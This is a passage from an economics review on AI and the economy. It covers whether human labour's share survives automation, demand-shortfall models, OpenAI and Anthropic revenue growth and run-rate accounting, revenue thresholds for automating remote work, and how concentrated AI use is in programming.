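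Spending surveys fit this account. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas has also run experiments in which people bid for art prints. When told that a print was the only copy, they valued it 44 percent more if a person had made it and 21 percent more if AI had been involved. He concludes that people see AI work as something anyone could reproduce. That is plausible for art, where rarity is much of what a buyer pays for, but it is weak evidence about whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse.

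Imas claims only that workers' share of income will remain substantial, not that it will rise. He expects this partly because relational work is already common. The categories he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

### Whether the human share would last

Trammell considers the same possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and concludes that human work will probably shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. He starts with the case for the opposite view, which is stronger than it first appears. In a version of his model, a person's satisfaction is

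u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, however many a person has, while human services can give at most 1. If N is 10, people care far more about machine-made goods overall.

The supply of human services is limited because there is at most one worker per person, but machines can keep making more of everything else. As they do, each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction, and its price falls. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending on human services depends on how N changes.

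| Machine-made goods (K) | Human share if N stays at 10 | Human share if N grows in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People have the same taste for human services in the middle and right-hand columns. In the middle column, they have as much as they want of everything machines can make, so they spend almost all their money on human services. In the right-hand column, inventors keep coming up with new machine-made goods that people want, and human services become a tiny part of spending.

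Trammell thinks history looks more like the right-hand column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on singers, because they invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today. Its recipe is unique and Americans now drink far more soda, but other companies kept inventing new drinks. AI could speed up this kind of invention.

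He also expects the time that human services take to become a bigger drawback. Going to a concert means giving up other ways to spend the evening, so as machine-made entertainment improves, people may stop going even if the tickets are free. People may also never have enough of some things, such as extra years of life. The outcome of a lawsuit or an advertising campaign depends partly on how much each side spends relative to the other, so both may keep buying more AI however much they already have.

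Imas objects that singers are the wrong example. If AI takes over a doctor's paperwork and even the diagnosis, patients may still want a doctor to explain the result and support them, and they may pay mainly for that. The size of the human sector depends heavily on this, because American spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is only 1.1 percent of GDP, while health care and education are many times larger. But patients and pupils have had no equally good machine to choose instead, so no one can tell from today's spending how much of it is for contact with a person.

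Both economists cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. He also found that labour's share of income fell anyway, because technology kept making capital more useful. The first finding supports Imas's account of what richer people want, but the second is a reason not to treat today's rich households as a guide to everyone's future. Imas replies that today's rich already choose among a huge variety of machine-made goods, which medieval lords didn't have. That makes their choices more informative, but it doesn't show what they would choose once new goods are invented.

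Researchers could settle much of this by tracking what households at the same level of real income spend over time. Suppose households with $50,000 to spend now put 20 percent of it into services they prefer to get from a person, and households with $200,000 put in 30 percent. If AI makes everyone as rich as the second group and nothing else changes, the share spent on these services rises to about 30 percent. But if new machine-made goods have meanwhile cut the second group's share to 15 percent, the share spent on human work falls below what either group spends now, even if richer households still spend a larger share on it than poorer ones.

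Ordinary spending surveys don't record whether buyers care that a person did the work. Imas proposes offering customers versions of the same service at different prices, some done entirely by machines and others with one task left to a person. Markets where people can already choose between human and automated services would be even more useful. Driverless taxis compete with human drivers in some cities, and Trammell thinks many passengers prefer the driverless ones. If customers in many such markets kept paying more for a person after the automated service had become equally good, AI's share of spending could level off for good, even if machines did nearly all other work.

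### When workers can't buy and owners don't want to

So far this has assumed that people have money to spend. In a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested to Imas, an island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who all live on fish and coconuts. Each owner is rich enough to eat as much as they want, which is 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves. Fish becomes cheap and total output rises. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester, and the workers have no other job to go to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

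Imas turns the parable into a simple model in which firms produce only what people will buy. Everyone together spends a fixed baseline amount, plus 90 cents of each dollar that goes to workers and 20 cents of each dollar that goes to owners. Output is then

Y = baseline spending / (1 − average share of each dollar spent)

If workers receive 60 percent of income, people spend an average of 62 cents of each dollar. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. Suppose AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, and lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each dollar, and output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52.

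The model seems implausibly fragile. With a baseline of 40, output falls as soon as the workers' share drops below 57 percent, so a shift of three points in income would be enough to shrink the economy. This happens because the money owners save disappears from the model. In a real economy, they lend or invest most of it, and somebody spends it on buildings and machines, which is also demand.

Imas therefore adds investment, which in his example would have to rise from 15 percent of output to over 50 percent to replace the lost consumption. Interest rates would normally fall until firms wanted to invest that much, but they can't fall far below zero. If firms also expect few customers, they may not invest even when borrowing is almost free, and output falls until people no longer want to save more than firms will invest.

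The economy would shrink in this way only if the owners wanted almost nothing more, firms had too few projects worth funding, and nobody redistributed the income. Imas thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold at the same time. People have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Patel finds it absurd that owners of very powerful AI would decline to build more data centres. Some owners also want wealth for its own sake, and Trammell notes that they tend to end up with most of the capital because they save the most.

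Redistribution would solve the problem. If all 110 islanders owned equal shares in the machines and each wanted as much as the owners do, they would buy 2,200 fish and coconuts a day instead of 200. Imas suggests a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. Even without redistribution, the workers could go back to fishing and gathering coconuts for one another, unless the owners also controlled the sea and the trees.

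A government would probably act if millions of people lost their jobs within a few months, as governments did during the pandemic. Imas worries more about a slow decline. American telephone companies took about twenty years to replace their operators, many of whom moved to worse-paid work, and no emergency forced the government to step in. A slow decline like this could hold back consumer spending, and with it the market for AI, without shrinking the economy.

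Seth Benzell and colleagues describe an almost opposite danger, too little saving, in *Robots Are Us*, a model that Imas summarizes. Young workers save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. As software lasts longer, it competes with the people who write it, wages fall and the next generation saves less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, with 65 percent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments plenty of time to encourage saving.

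If demand were collapsing as it does on the island, consumer spending would fall, factories and data centres would stand idle and interest rates would drop towards zero, even as AI kept improving. The AI boom has so far done the reverse. Morningstar estimates that investment in AI added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025, and suggests that the main effect of this investment may have been to raise interest rates.

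## Growth in AI company revenue as an indicator

Any forecast of when AI might do most of the economy's work depends heavily on which trend it extends. Erdil points out that no benchmark measures how much remote work AI could take over. Extending the trend in labour's share of US income would put automation a century or more away, while people who judge by how impressive AI seems often expect it within a few years. He considers revenue the most reliable trend, since it shows what people are willing to pay for. Revenue also helps pay for the computing power behind the next models, so a change in its growth can affect how fast AI improves.

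### The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic combined

You and Bye combine the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers switching between them don't count as growth.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

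Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100 percent a year. In a naive calculation by You and Bye, AI revenue triples every year and matches the world economy in about six years. The same trend gives earlier dates to check. The leading AI companies would match the largest technology companies within one to two years, and in less than four years their annual revenue would equal the amount the world economy now adds in a year.

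Whether such growth can last depends partly on how much of it comes from better models and how much from diffusion. Diffusion slows after a few years, once most of the likely customers have signed up, but models can keep adding revenue for as long as they improve. You and Bye leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own round of diffusion or whether the whole market eventually fills up.

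Anthropic's amended share prospectus reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much as they did then. Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all its customers, those it had a year ago now supply nearly three quarters of its revenue.

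So Anthropic has grown mainly by selling more to existing customers. Some of that growth comes from progress in AI, because the newer models can do more. But some could come from diffusion inside each firm, as AI spreads from a few programmers to whole departments, and the retention figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

### The wage bill as a threshold

Erdil bases a forecast on revenue growth by estimating how much AI companies would earn if AI did all the work that people can do remotely. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same proportions would give about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer jobs that can be done remotely.

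The generative AI market of about $200 billion in August 2026 would have to grow a hundredfold to reach that threshold. If it tripled every year, this would take

ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Erdil's preferred forecast has the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. Starting from the same $200 billion and the same initial pace, the market would need about 14 and a half years.

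| Market size | Years if it triples every year | Years if growth slows by 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $800 billion | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| $1.6 trillion | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| $3.2 trillion | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| $6.4 trillion | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| $12.8 trillion | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| $20 trillion | 4.2 | 14.5 |

The steady path reaches $20 trillion in late 2030 and the slowing path in early 2041, or about 2043 if growth slows smoothly instead of in steps. After one year, the market is worth $600 billion on the steady path and about $530 billion on the slowing one, a gap that measurement errors could easily hide. After two years, the figures are $1.8 trillion and $1.0 trillion. Revenue should therefore be far more useful for telling the paths apart in 2028 than in 2027.

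In April 2025, Erdil calculated from Nvidia's revenue that the threshold was seven to eight years away if growth did not slow. He also noticed that Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023. If that linear trend continued, the threshold would be centuries away, which he thought far too pessimistic. He gave AI about a 30 percent chance of automating all remote work within ten years.

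The weakest part of the method is the assumption that AI's work would cost as much as people's work does now. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the human wage, AI could do all of today's remote work for $2 trillion a year. The market would reach that level in about two years on the steady path and about three and a half on the slowing one. But $2 trillion in revenue could also mean that AI was doing a tenth of the work at full human prices, so it would take data on the price of completed jobs to tell the two cases apart.

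### When internet revenue slowed down

Erdil's main precedent for a slowdown is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Growth slowed about tenfold when the dotcom boom ended. The total is still below $10 trillion, whereas the 1990s trend would have taken it past $20 trillion in 2005. After adjusting for inflation, Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000.

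He doesn't say which companies he counts, but $800 billion is high enough for 2000 that it probably includes network equipment as well as websites. By that broad definition, internet revenue had passed 2 percent of world output before its growth slowed. Generative AI revenue is at 0.16 percent, so it would have to grow about fifteenfold to reach the same share.

The dotcom boom is good evidence that revenue can stop doubling every year with little warning. It is weaker evidence about what a technology will go on to do, because people kept finding new uses for the internet for decades after its revenue growth collapsed. Erdil thinks AI could escape the limits that stopped the dotcom boom if it automates work across the whole economy.

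### How companies calculate a run rate

Most reports of AI revenue give a run rate, because it is available sooner than booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts. According to Ehsan, Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. A one-time burst of work that brings in an extra $500 million within a 28-day period therefore raises the run rate by $6.5 billion. Holidays can also move the figure, and it can include fees from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules.

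When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its booked revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, puts its booked revenue for that year at nearly $4.6 billion. Its run rate of $81 billion on 31 October 2026 also exceeds its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($68 billion). Neither measure is wrong, but comparing one company's run rate with another's booked revenue would be a serious mistake.

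AI companies' revenues are also hard to compare because the companies record cloud sales differently. When a customer pays $100 to use Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps part of the money, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Both methods follow US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

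OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run rate differently, which explains why news reports put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in September 2026 and at $50 billion in October. OpenAI had prepared the higher figure, using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Parekh's figure of about $70 billion is probably the same one. By OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was almost $50 billion in September, which Reuters confirmed in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (KSL).

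The choice of accounting method can also distort revenue growth. If a customer switches from buying on OpenAI's website to spending the same amount through a cloud company that keeps $20 of every $100, OpenAI's revenue from that customer falls by a fifth. The same switch by an Anthropic customer wouldn't change Anthropic's revenue.

### Whether growth slowed in autumn 2026

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, and quarterly growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. The revenue added each quarter also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. This is stronger evidence of a slowdown than the fall in percentage growth, which would happen even if the company added the same amount every quarter.

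Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo attributes most of the decline to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore poor evidence of weak demand, and Anthropic probably paid extra for computing at short notice because it had more customers than it had planned for.

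Anthropic's run rate then rose about 14 percent in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion. At that pace, it would grow 48 percent a quarter, almost exactly the third-quarter rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had expected growth to pick up again. He attributes the weak summer mainly to models that customers liked less than earlier ones and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer.

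OpenAI's results look contradictory. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third and nearly tripled in a year. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* calls this a rebound from a period of slower growth. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. That was about 20 percent below the company's expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

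Both accounts can be true, since the strong quarter ended in September and the stall came afterwards. In reply to the report, OpenAI said its business run rate had doubled, but that also happened in the third quarter. The reports of its losses are harder to reconcile. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, while *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives $13.5 billion. The two figures may leave out different costs.

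The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI is the best available test of a slowdown. It was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye. At the end of October, it was about $131 billion ($81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI).

| Period in 2026 | Combined run rate | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $30 billion to $55 billion | 3.4 months |
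| April to July | $55 billion to $105 billion | 4.3 months |
| August to October | $105 billion to $131 billion | 9.4 months |

Revenue has most recently grown at a pace of about 2.4-fold a year, slower than in 2024 or 2025 and below the tripling that many extrapolations assume. Using the $70 billion figure for OpenAI, which reflects a change of accounting method, would give a total of $151 billion and a pace of 4.3-fold a year, hiding most of the slowdown.

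Revenue growth has therefore slowed, at least for now. The dates and amounts are rough, and You and Bye warn against taking calculations like these literally, but modest errors wouldn't bring the doubling time back to four months. It is much less clear that the slowdown will last. Three months is a short period, and this one includes August. GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, is also an obvious explanation for OpenAI's stall.

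Other companies may also have taken some of the missing growth. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model is gaining market share and that Amazon has released an open model. If customers are only moving to other paid models, the whole market may have slowed less than its two leaders. Nobody can check this properly, because Google doesn't publish its revenue from AI models separately. Chinese companies are too small to make up much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading ones earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers who switch to free open models may still pay for computing, but much of what they used to spend disappears from the market's revenue.

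The most recent apparent slowdown in revenue growth soon reversed. In early 2026, Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 7-fold a year since July 2025, down from 10-fold, and suggested that the company's growth might have started to slow. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly both expected slower growth in 2026 than their past trends implied. Anthropic's revenue run rate then more than tripled in one quarter.

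Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue alone won't show clearly whether its growth has stalled. If its run rate kept rising by 14 percent a month after October, the company would book about $22 billion for the quarter, and if growth stopped at the end of October, it would still book about $20 billion. The run rates at the end of December would differ more, at about $105 billion in the first case and $81 billion in the second. The run rate is less reliable than booked revenue, but it would show a stall months earlier.

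### Counting the whole industry

Estimates of the whole industry's revenue differ far more than estimates for one company. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1,478 billion. The lowest, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, covers only what American businesses spent on generative AI. The highest, from the research firm Gartner, includes $298 billion of smartphones with AI features, and generative AI models make up less than one percent of the total.

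Dubach also adds up the revenue that companies disclose, which shows how much double counting matters. Chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and software firms together had about $386 billion of annual AI revenue around the start of 2026. Excluding chips, which cloud companies buy in order to sell computing, leaves about $131 billion. Some of the remaining revenue is also counted twice. For example, about $11 billion of Microsoft's AI run rate came from selling OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's run rate included revenue from the same sales. After these and similar adjustments, Dubach's total is about $123 billion.

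Only $63 billion to $73 billion of this rests on what Dubach calls audit-grade disclosure, meaning official company filings or dollar figures that executives gave to investors. The rest comes from press reports, chief executives' remarks and outside estimates. Any of these totals could serve as an indicator if researchers tracked it over time using the same definition. Comparing one year's narrow total with the next year's broad one would make revenue appear to boom even if it hadn't.

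Nvidia's revenue, which Erdil prefers because the company publishes it every quarter, measures how much AI companies and cloud providers are investing. They can invest for years before revenue from customers covers what they spent. Some suppliers also fund their own customers. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their cloud services, so Ehsan finds it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment. Nvidia and several cloud companies have likewise helped to finance the leading AI developers. What outside customers pay for AI is therefore a better measure of demand than sales of chips and cloud services to AI companies.

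Even an accurate revenue total would overstate AI companies' own contribution to GDP. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion revenue for computing and infrastructure, so its value added was roughly $7 billion at most. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about 0.05 percent of world output, and its value added closer to 0.02 percent.

Not all AI revenue from business customers adds to GDP. If a law firm pays $100 for AI and charges its clients the same fees as before, its value added falls by $100. GDP rises only if the firm produces more or the people it no longer needs find other work.

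### How revenue pays for the next models

Revenue from better models helps pay for the computing power behind their successors, in the loop described earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. Epoch AI notes that growing revenue and outside investment have paid for both companies' rising share of the world's chips.

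AI companies have needed outside investment. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, calculate that Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Both figures were more than twice Uber's loss per dollar of revenue in 2016. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was about three cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost at least $1.09.

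Anthropic's revenue now nearly covers its spending. OpenAI still gets about half of what it spends from investors, and how much they will invest depends on how fast they expect revenue to grow. A slowdown in revenue could therefore reduce OpenAI's computing budget both by bringing in less cash and by discouraging investors. Forlini mentions reports that OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its asking valuation. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion left, enough for nearly three years at that rate.

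Anthropic has less need of new investors in the short run, but it has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Rijo says the commitments cover the next two decades. Equal annual payments would be about $45 billion, or two thirds of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Without revenue growth, the company could afford this only by spending much less on everything else, and larger payments in the early years would make it harder.

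### How much revenue investors need

Cloud companies are spending on data centres because they expect AI revenue to grow enormously. Bernstein and Cummings compare several independent estimates of how much growth these companies need, which range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year by 2030. This is five to six times what the companies earn from AI now on a very broad definition, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion. On a narrower definition, which puts current revenue at $200 billion, total revenue would have to grow 13- to 16-fold by the end of 2030, or about 1.8- to 1.9-fold every year.

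Growth could slow considerably and still meet this target. On the slowing path in the table above, the market takes 14 and a half years to reach Erdil's threshold but passes $2.8 trillion at the end of 2030. Revenue of about $3 trillion would justify the investment but would be only 15 percent of what the world pays for remote work, so investors could succeed without AI being close to dominating the economy.

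AI could still be growing despite a shortfall in revenue. If the market reached $1.5 trillion in 2030, it would be more than seven times its present size, but many investors would still have lost money, either because they built too much too soon or because competition lowered prices and passed most of the benefit to customers. Bernstein and Cummings believe that the AI sector is in a financial bubble, yet Cummings expects somebody to earn trillions of dollars from AI eventually. He doubts only that the profits will arrive fast enough to justify companies' current spending.

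The estimates also depend on how much the companies build. If they had spent half as much on data centres, they would need roughly half as much revenue, although AI would be just as useful. A shortfall therefore compares revenue with what the companies expected when they invested, and those expectations could have been too high or too low.

A large revenue shortfall could still slow improvements in AI capability by cutting off the money for new data centres, even if researchers had hit no technical limit and customers still wanted better models. Dubach proposes an early test of whether revenue is catching up with investment. He will drop his concern if audit-grade AI revenue reaches $200 billion by the end of 2026, and consider it confirmed if the figure is still below $150 billion at the end of 2027. By then, he expects cloud companies to have spent about $1.2 trillion on new equipment and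 buildings in two years.

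## How widely AI revenue and use spread across sectors

Total revenue shows how much customers pay for AI but not what they use it for. If demand from programmers levels off, further growth will have to come from other kinds of work. That growth could be slow, because a general AI system usually needs some adapting before it can do a particular job.

### The cost of the last mile

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their work checking food quality, which a camera with image-recognition software could do instead. With five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year, the bakery could save at most about $14,400 a year. But somebody would first have to teach the software what good and bad flour look like in this bakery, then test and install it, which costs almost as much for five bakers as for five hundred.

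A firm gains from such a system if

n × (v − c) > F

An AI system covers its cost when n, the number of workers who do the task, reaches F/(v − c). Here v is the yearly saving per worker, c is the yearly running cost per worker, and F is the fixed cost of adapting the system, spread over the years it lasts. Brookings calls this threshold the minimum viable scale. In the bakery, v is $2,880. If F were $150,000 a year and c were zero (both invented figures), only bakeries with more than 52 bakers would adopt the system.

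The article summarizes a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. The researchers listed 414 tasks in American jobs that such software could take over and asked people who do them how accurate it would have to be. They compared the cost of a system that accurate with the wages it would save. Automation was worth the cost for only 23 percent of the work, measured by the wages paid for it. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm with over a million employees couldn't profitably automate 15 percent of it.

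Small and varied markets could therefore go without AI even when it is good enough to serve them, but this needn't be permanent. The most that a system could cost and still be worth building ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks in the study to at least $100 million for others. Because the values are so spread out, each tenfold fall in cost makes roughly the same number of further tasks worth automating. If costs keep falling by a constant percentage each year, use spreads at a steady pace, although its percentage growth slows.

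Suppliers can also divide the fixed cost among customers. A company that sold the same flour inspection system to a hundred small bakeries could charge each $1,500 for the adaptation. Brookings estimates that if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be profitable for as much as 88 percent of vision work. Sharing the cost only works where customers need the same thing, because a supplier that made a separate version for every bakery would have to pay the fixed cost a hundred times.

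### Agents that need less adapting

The study used wages from 2022 and assumed that developers would customize a vision model for each use. A current general model can check a photograph of flour against a written description of what to reject, which reduces much of the fixed cost to the time spent writing and testing the description.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that agents are spreading beyond their first market. The number of active users of Codex, which OpenAI designed for programming, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it rose fastest outside software development. About 27 percent of users now rely on "skills", which are reusable instructions for a complex piece of work. One person can write a skill and share it, so others don't have to adapt the agent to that work themselves.

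OpenAI employed or paid all six researchers. Fast growth from a small base can also still leave few users outside programming. Even inside OpenAI, use grew unevenly. From November 2025 to June 2026, the AI output generated by the median employee rose about 13-fold in legal roles and more than 50-fold among researchers.

A better model doesn't remove the fixed cost of changing the firm itself. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces, which takes managers' time in every firm. Since all 58 companies had already adopted Claude, the interviews can't show how many others decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

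Small firms mostly use AI for tasks where it needs little adapting. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small-business owners. Productivity was the most common use, at 66 percent, followed by marketing text at 64 percent. Only 15 percent used AI to write or debug software. Graduates of a business course probably aren't typical owners, but their answers fit the last-mile argument, since a chatbot can write an advertisement without any setup.

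### Measures of concentration

Programming is a kind of work, not a sector. When a bank buys a coding agent, the purchase counts as programming if researchers sort spending by use, and as finance if they sort it by customer. Either method can show how far AI has spread, as long as researchers use the same one throughout.

Let x_i be sector i's share of all AI spending and w_i its share of all wages. The simplest measure of concentration is the largest x_i. The Herfindahl index uses every sector:

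H = sum over all sectors of x_i²

H is 1 if a single sector does all the spending and 1/n if n sectors spend equal amounts, so 1/H gives the equivalent number of equal-sized sectors. Neither measure takes account of how big the sectors are in the wider economy. For that, researchers can divide each sector's AI spending by its wage bill, or calculate the gap between spending and wages:

G = ½ × sum over all sectors of |x_i − w_i|

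G is the fraction of AI spending that would have to move to a different sector for spending to match wages.

The table shows an invented economy with three sectors. Yearly wages are $500 billion in software, $1,250 billion in health care and $250 billion in law.

| | At the start | Later, case A | Later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending in software | $60 billion | $40 billion | $150 billion |
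| AI spending in health care | $30 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| AI spending in law | $10 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| Total AI spending | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Largest share | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Herfindahl index (H) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Gap from wages (G) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| AI spending as a share of wages | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In case A, all three measures of concentration fall, but the market has stopped growing because software firms have cut their spending by as much as other firms have raised theirs. In case B, concentration rises while the market doubles. Falling concentration is therefore a good sign for AI's growth only if total spending is also rising, which the ratio of spending to wages shows best.

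A related calculation shows how much other work would have to make up for a stall in programming. If programming brings in a fraction x of revenue and stops growing, and the whole market is to grow by a factor g, everything else has to grow by a factor of

(g − x)/(1 − x)

If AI revenue from programming stayed flat, revenue from all other uses would have to grow for the market to triple in a year. It would have to grow fourfold if programming is now a third of the market, and fivefold if it is half.

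### How much of AI is programming

A market study by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, including $4.0 billion on coding tools. Among applications for particular departments, coding took 55 percent of spending and IT, the next largest, took 10 percent. The departments' shares give a Herfindahl index of about 0.34, the same concentration as if three departments split the spending equally. Coding's share was about 31 percent in 2024, and spending on it rose sevenfold in a year, from $550 million.

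Spending on applications other than coding also grew quickly in 2025. The growth rates that Tully and colleagues give for each category imply that it rose nearly fourfold, and their overall total for 2024 implies an even faster rise. Total application spending would therefore have more than tripled even if spending on coding had not grown.

These figures exclude the $12.5 billion that businesses paid for direct access to models, which the study doesn't break down by use. Much of that went to programming. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annual revenue. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, had a run rate of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Programming's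 share of Anthropic's revenue was probably higher than Claude Code's alone, because tools such as Cursor pay for Claude separately.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares conversations with the tasks of different occupations. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) found that 35 percent of conversations on its chat service matched computing and mathematical jobs. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) put these jobs at roughly 30 percent of Claude use, compared with 4 percent of American employment. If we use employment in place of wages, G is at least 0.26. Even if people in these jobs earn twice the average, G is at least 0.22. The comparison with American employment is rough because Claude's users live all over the world.

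| What is counted | Programming's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on department-specific AI applications, 2025 | 55% | Tully and colleagues |
| Spending on all AI applications, 2025 | 21% | Tully and colleagues |
| Anthropic's run rate, Claude Code only, February 2026 | 18% | Futurum Group |
| Claude chat conversations that match computing jobs, February 2026 | 35% | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations that produce code or technical work, spring 2026 | about 17% | Anthropic |

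Programming's share of spending is probably well above its share of conversations in the bottom row. That row covers Claude's chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, but leaves out Claude Code. It also counts every conversation equally, whether it produces a recipe or a working app. Conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. If a sixth of conversations produced code and each used three times as many tokens as the others, they would account for 38 percent of all tokens. Claude Code also runs on Anthropic's more expensive Opus models in 54 percent of sessions, compared with 10 percent for chat and Cowork.

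The most common tasks can lose share for reasons other than AI use spreading to more kinds of work. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of chat conversations, partly because programmers were moving from the chat service to Claude Code and partly because coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Coursework fell in part because students in some countries were on holiday. Among customers who connect Claude to their own software, the share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28 to 33 percent between August and February. Even 33 percent may understate the concentration, because Claude Code breaks a programming project into small requests that count as many different tasks.

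Use outside programming hasn't grown evenly either. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that education rose from about 9 to over 12 percent of Claude use between the start of 2025 and August, while business and financial work fell from 6 to 3 percent. The amount of business and financial use may still have grown, since total use was growing very fast.

### How many firms use AI

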